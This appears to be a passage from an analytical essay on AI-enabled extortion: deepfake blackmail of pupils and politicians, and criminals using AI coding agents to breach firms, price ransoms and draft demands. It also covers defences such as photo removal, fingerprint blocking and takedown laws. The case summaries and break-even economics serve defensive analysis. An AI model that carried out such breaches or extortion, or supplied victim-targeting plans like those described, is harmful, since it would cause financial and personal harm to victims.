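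The Guardian's *UK schools should remove pupils’ online photos as AI blackmail threat grows* (2026) reports that the National Crime Agency and child-safety experts advised schools to remove identifiable pictures of pupils from their websites and social media. The Department for Education asked school leaders only to consider limiting how publicly they share images. Claire Archibald, a director at Browne Jacobson, argued against removing all pictures. Schools can also use photographs taken from behind or at a distance.

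Taking photographs down removes the blackmailers' material before they make a threat, which refusing to pay can't do. But it doesn't remove copies already downloaded, and pupils' faces also appear on their own accounts and their parents'. In the Aidos survey, 52% of heads said their schools updated published pictures only every two or three years, which means many of these photographs have been public for a long time.

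Schools that remove pictures from their websites may also shift the threat to schools that are slower to do so, because blackmailers can see which sites still show faces. Mexican car thieves similarly knew which new Fords carried a tracking device. If nearly all schools removed their pictures, blackmailers would have to turn to sports clubs, dance schools or families, and total blackmail would fall only if those targets were harder to exploit.

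### Firms

*Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes extortion run largely by the company's own coding agent, software that can carry out long tasks by itself. One criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the stolen files but did not encrypt any. The agent studied each victim's finances to set the ransom and wrote each a separate demand with a deadline of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic banned the accounts.

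Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases up to August 2026. In one, a Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from a single victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million from the victim or a buyer. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.

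Outsiders have also documented cases. Satter's *Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX’s Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (2026) draws on chat logs that Aur0ra, a new ransomware gang, accidentally left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes an inexperienced attacker whose records researchers also obtained. The security company Sysdig found JadePuffer, which Constantin's *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (2026) presents as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent planned and carried out from start to finish.

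| Case | Organisations breached | Demand | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone operator, reported August 2025 | At least 17 | $75,000–500,000, occasionally more | Anthropic did not say |
| Aur0ra, April–May 2026 | 7 with AI's help | Not disclosed | One victim appeared on the gang's leak site, which usually means it did not pay |
| Inexperienced attacker, reported June 2026 | At least 14 | Unclear | His logs contain no sign that he made money |
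| JadePuffer, reported July 2026 | 1 | A ransom in Bitcoin | Unknown |
| Russian-speaking data thief, reported September 2026 | 1 | $1.5–2.5 million | Anthropic did not say |

AI seems to have saved the attackers mostly labour and training. Eyal Sela of Gambit Security, which found the Aur0ra logs, estimated that the AI tool made the gang 30% to 50% faster. If the labour in a targeted attack costs $20,000, as assumed earlier, working 50% faster would cut that to about $13,300. On Galinkin's figures, the break-even payment rate would then fall from 14–26% to 10–19%. Refusal could still make such attacks unprofitable at those rates.

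AI agents that carry out most of an attack could make extortion profitable even if far fewer victims paid. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) reports researchers' estimate that a hacker spent about $5,000 to breach more than 100 companies' websites, or at most $50 per breach. Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) adds that the agents attacked more than 1,200 sites, or about $4 per attempt. This campaign is evidence about the cost of breaking in, not about ransoms. But if an extorter could breach firms for $50 each and a typical payer gave $10,000, one payer in every 200 breached firms would cover the cost of the break-ins.

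Some attackers have also used AI at their victims' expense. Anthropic found that ShinyHunters affiliates had used one victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Extortion with AI still involves human work and risk. Michael Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, said a person had still chosen JadePuffer's victim, provided the servers and supplied login details from an earlier break-in, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Someone must also collect and launder any ransom. The risk of arrest may have risen, because an agent's logs record what its user asked for. The inexperienced attacker asked the AI to edit a CV with his full name on it, and later revealed his home internet address. Researchers believe he is a young man in Addis Ababa.

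None of the accounts in the table includes a confirmed payment, but this is only weak evidence that every victim refused. In Coveware's cases, 15% of victims of data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026. If each of the 17 organisations in the 2025 campaign had been that likely to pay, there would have been a 94% chance of at least one payment of $75,000 or more. They may have been less likely to pay, since an unknown criminal has no record of keeping promises.

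The 2025 campaign also suggests that refusing to pay could shift the harm to people named in the stolen files. Anthropic's simulated "profit plan", based on what the agent wrote for the criminal, lists other ways to make money from a charity's or institution's files, such as selling the data or threatening major donors one by one. Somebody used to have to read the files to find those donors, but software can now do this cheaply. An organisation that refuses to pay should therefore warn the people in its stolen records that they may receive demands of their own.

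There is less evidence that refusal has pushed AI-using criminals towards other organisations. The Russian-speaking thief did change targets, later attacking about 30 AI companies in four days. But the thief's stated goal was access to an unreleased AI model, and nothing suggests that a refused ransom prompted the change.

### Officials

Ministers and legislators have received fake sexual images of themselves in several waves since 2024, mostly in Asia.

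| When and where | Who received threats | Demand | Known payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, Singapore | More than 70 people, including MPs | Contact by email | One person lost S$20,000 |
| November 2024, Hong Kong | Legislators | Not reported | Not reported |
| November 2024, Singapore | More than 100 recipients in over 30 government agencies | 50,000 USDT, a digital currency worth about $50,000 | None reported by 28 November |
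| September 2025, Malaysia | At least nine lawmakers, including ministers | $100,000 | Not reported |
| March–April 2026, Singapore | At least three people at their work addresses | A reply to the email | Not reported |

The April 2024 threats came as letters. Gutzy Asia's *Extortion letters hit over 70 people in Singapore, including politicians* (2024) reports that a 50-year-old recipient lost S$20,000. Spread over 70 letters, that loss is about S$286 each, far more than a letter costs to print and post. Three of the MPs, including the foreign minister, openly refused, announcing on social media that they had gone to the police (Bernama's *Singapore Fm, Several Mps Receive Letters With Fake Distasteful Images, Threats* (2024)).

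A larger wave followed seven months later, this time by email. The Straits Times' *Political office holders, govt agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* (2024) listed five Cabinet ministers among 12 male office-holders who received the emails. According to the *Statement on Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions* (2024) from Singapore's Ministry of Health, staff at public hospitals and clinics received similar emails and reported no losses.

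The government responded within two days. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information told the public in *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024) that every email had the same text and the same picture, apart from the face. This probably protected recipients better than the advice not to pay, because a picture known to have been reused with a hundred other faces is unconvincing. The announcement would have been much less useful if the sender had made a different picture for each person.

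Refusal and quick reporting did not end the threats. In September 2025 Malaysian politicians received identical emails demanding twice as much as the Singapore ones, according to The Vibes' *Govt vows firm action over AI-generated blackmail emails sent to nine lawmakers* (2025). The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Harrassment Emails Involving Digitally Modified Images* (2026) then described at least three new cases. Police had received more than 20 reports during the 2024 wave, so the threats may have become rarer in Singapore. But nobody has established whether one group sent all the emails, so a fall in Singapore and a rise in Malaysia could mean either that a gang moved or that two unconnected gangs each tried once.

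The 2024 refusals also don't show that the emails lost money. If 2% of recipients paid, there would still be about a 13% chance that nobody in a group of 100 did, and the sender would earn an average of $1,000 per email. If each email cost 40 cents, the sender would break even with one payer in 125,000. A campaign this cheap can continue even if every politician in a country refuses, provided that someone elsewhere pays.

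The latest Singapore emails asked only for a reply, which lets the extorter find the few frightened people before bargaining. This fits the prediction that when messages are easy to produce, extorters are limited by how much negotiating they can do. Recipients are better off ignoring such an email than sending a defiant reply, which confirms that someone reads the address.

### Lowering the value of the threat

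Fingerprint blocking reduces what a victim gains by paying, because it prevents some of the harm the extortionist threatens. In the school case, the Internet Watch Foundation could act before anyone had published the pictures. Adults can use StopNCII, a similar service run by the charity behind Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline.

Blocking fails when the extorter makes a new picture. The fingerprints these services use are designed to survive resizing and small edits, but a new picture of the same person has a different fingerprint. Victims can also submit only the files they have. The Singapore emails contained a supposed screenshot from a video, so blocking the screenshot would not have blocked the video if one had existed. In the school case, analysts had to assess about 150 images, which the blackmailers could easily have replaced.

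Private messages are a larger gap. Participating companies can check public uploads, but an end-to-end encrypted service can't check the pictures its users send unless it does so on their phones. According to Desai, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection estimates that nine in ten teenage victims of sexual violence in Canada experience harm through private messaging.

In the earlier example, a victim faced an $800 demand. Exposure would do $20,000 of harm, and paying was worth $1,200 because it cut the chance of exposure from 10% to 4%. Suppose $5,000 of the harm comes from public posts and $15,000 from messages to family and colleagues. If blocking stopped every public post but no private messages, paying would still be worth $900, and the victim would still be tempted to pay the $800. If it also stopped half of the private messages, paying would be worth only $450.

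Takedown laws apply after publication. Under the Take It Down Act, a platform must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the US Federal Trade Commission runs a service for victims (Pixel Magazine's *Homem condenado a 15 anos por extorquir mulheres com pornografia IA* (2026)). This limits how long strangers can see the picture, but it does little about a copy that reached the victim's mother in the first minute, and the removal duty doesn't cover email.

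The criminal part of the law raises the expected punishment only for offenders whom police can find. Strahler lived near his victims. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports experts' warnings that such prosecutions are becoming more difficult. Someone who emails ministers from an unknown country faces a much lower risk of punishment.

*Who Gets Deepfaked?* (Shultz, 2026) examines whether deepfake laws protect politicians. An audit of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the European Union found 138 women and nine men who were depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, or one in 14 of the women and one in 500 of the men. Exposure was no lower in countries with specific deepfake laws, which Shultz attributes to poor enforcement. The comparison can't show whether the laws work, because some are very new and countries with more fakes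 may have legislated sooner.

More than a month after the authorities seized one website, Shultz could still find 47 records from it through Google. People can also make the images with software on their own computers, where no platform can intervene.

Shultz's figures cover published fakes rather than extortion, but they weaken the case for paying. A woman in parliament faces a fair chance that strangers will publish fakes of her without demanding anything, and paying an extorter would not stop them. The Singapore office-holders who received demands in the 2024 wave were all men, whereas published fakes affect women politicians most.

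### Which cases come to light

Public cases leave out many failed attempts. A person who deletes an obviously fake picture has little reason to report it, and police statistics count only reported attempts. During the November 2024 wave, the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Extortionary Emails* (2024) mentioned more than 20 reports, while the government's technology agency had received more than 100 by the next day. Civil servants had an office to report to, while members of the public who received the same email mostly had only the police.

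Quiet payments are even harder to count. A minister, head teacher or company that pays to suppress a fake would lose the secrecy they paid for by reporting the payment. The two Delhi payments came to light because the extorter kept demanding money until the victim went to the police. As on the Reddit forum for sextortion victims, people who paid once and heard nothing more are probably missing, which makes paying look worse than it is. Refusals that led to nothing are missing too, which makes refusing look more dangerous than it is.

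The cases against firms are also biased towards careless criminals. Researchers know about Aur0ra's chats because the gang left a server open, and about the inexperienced attacker because they obtained his logs. Anthropic can see how criminals use its models, but not their Bitcoin wallets or what they do with another company's software. Firms that trace ransoms can see payments but don't know whether AI carried out the attacks. To measure how often AI-run extortion succeeds, researchers would have to match the AI companies' records of attacks, including those that earned nothing, with ransom payments.
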